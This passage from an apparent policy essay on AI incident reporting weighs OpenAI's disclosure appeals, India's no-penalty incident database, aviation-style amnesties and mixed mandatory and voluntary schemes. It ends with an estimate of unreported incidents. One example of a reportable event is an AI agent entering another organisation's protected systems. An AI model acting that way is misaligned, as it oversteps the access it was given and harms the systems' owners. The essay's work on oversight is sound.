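Under OpenAI's framework, employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This is an improvement on November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found no information about any framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI. But the slowest track covers the cases in which outsiders may most need a warning, although OpenAI may choose to issue an initial notice earlier. The final appeal also goes to the people with the most to lose from publication.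 Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulation, under which an outside body could hear such appeals.

The sixth premise therefore mostly holds for visible failures at banks, whose customers would expose a missing report. For AI developers it holds only when an outsider is likely to find the incident or the company chooses to be candid.

### Penalties and amnesties

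India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend a different way to encourage candour, a national database of AI incidents to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. An engineer could then describe a mistake honestly without creating evidence against the company.

A promise not to punish gives a firm little reason to report an incident that nobody else knows about. It also removes only the government's own penalties. An AI developer may fear lawsuits and bad publicity more than a fine, and India's government cannot stop a lawsuit in California. A complete amnesty would also let a careless developer keep reporting the same failure without fixing it.

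Strict sanctions punish firms that are caught hiding an incident, but they also make reporting riskier if the report can lead to a fine for the underlying failure. A developer facing such sanctions has good reason to let its lawyers write the report, and perhaps to avoid learning too much about the incident.

American aviation combines the two. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA's system within ten days will generally escape a penalty from the FAA, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. An AI law could similarly waive or reduce the fine for an incident if the developer reported it promptly and completely and fixed the cause. It would keep heavy fines for leaving incidents out of the log, falsifying entries or ignoring the same fault twice.

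### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

CSET concludes that mandatory, voluntary and public reporting each have gaps when used alone, and recommends using all three with a common set of required information. Wei and Heim would also run more than one system, to separate learning from accountability. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, dispatchers and technicians, alongside its mandatory rules.

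Mandatory reporting suits serious events that are fairly easy to define, such as the theft of model weights or an agent's entry into another organisation's protected systems. If reporting these events were voluntary, the least candid developer would gain an advantage. Voluntary reporting suits ambiguous events and near misses, because people who are unsure whether something is odd enough to mention are more likely to report it if doing so cannot hurt them. Voluntary reports should therefore go to a body that cannot fine the developer.

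Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members use the agreement. Such sharing could spread a technical warning quickly, but developers choose what to share and the public learns nothing from it.

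Purely voluntary arrangements are common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. A voluntary arrangement may be enough for a country that mainly wants to learn from incidents abroad, but it would not have given anyone the power to check OpenAI's account of RubyGems.

An authority can also compare outsiders' reports with developers' own to estimate how many incidents it is missing. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, outsiders report 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 50 in total, of which 24 are on neither list. The real total would probably be higher, because a conspicuous incident is more likely to appear on both lists than one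 that left no traces outside the developer's network.
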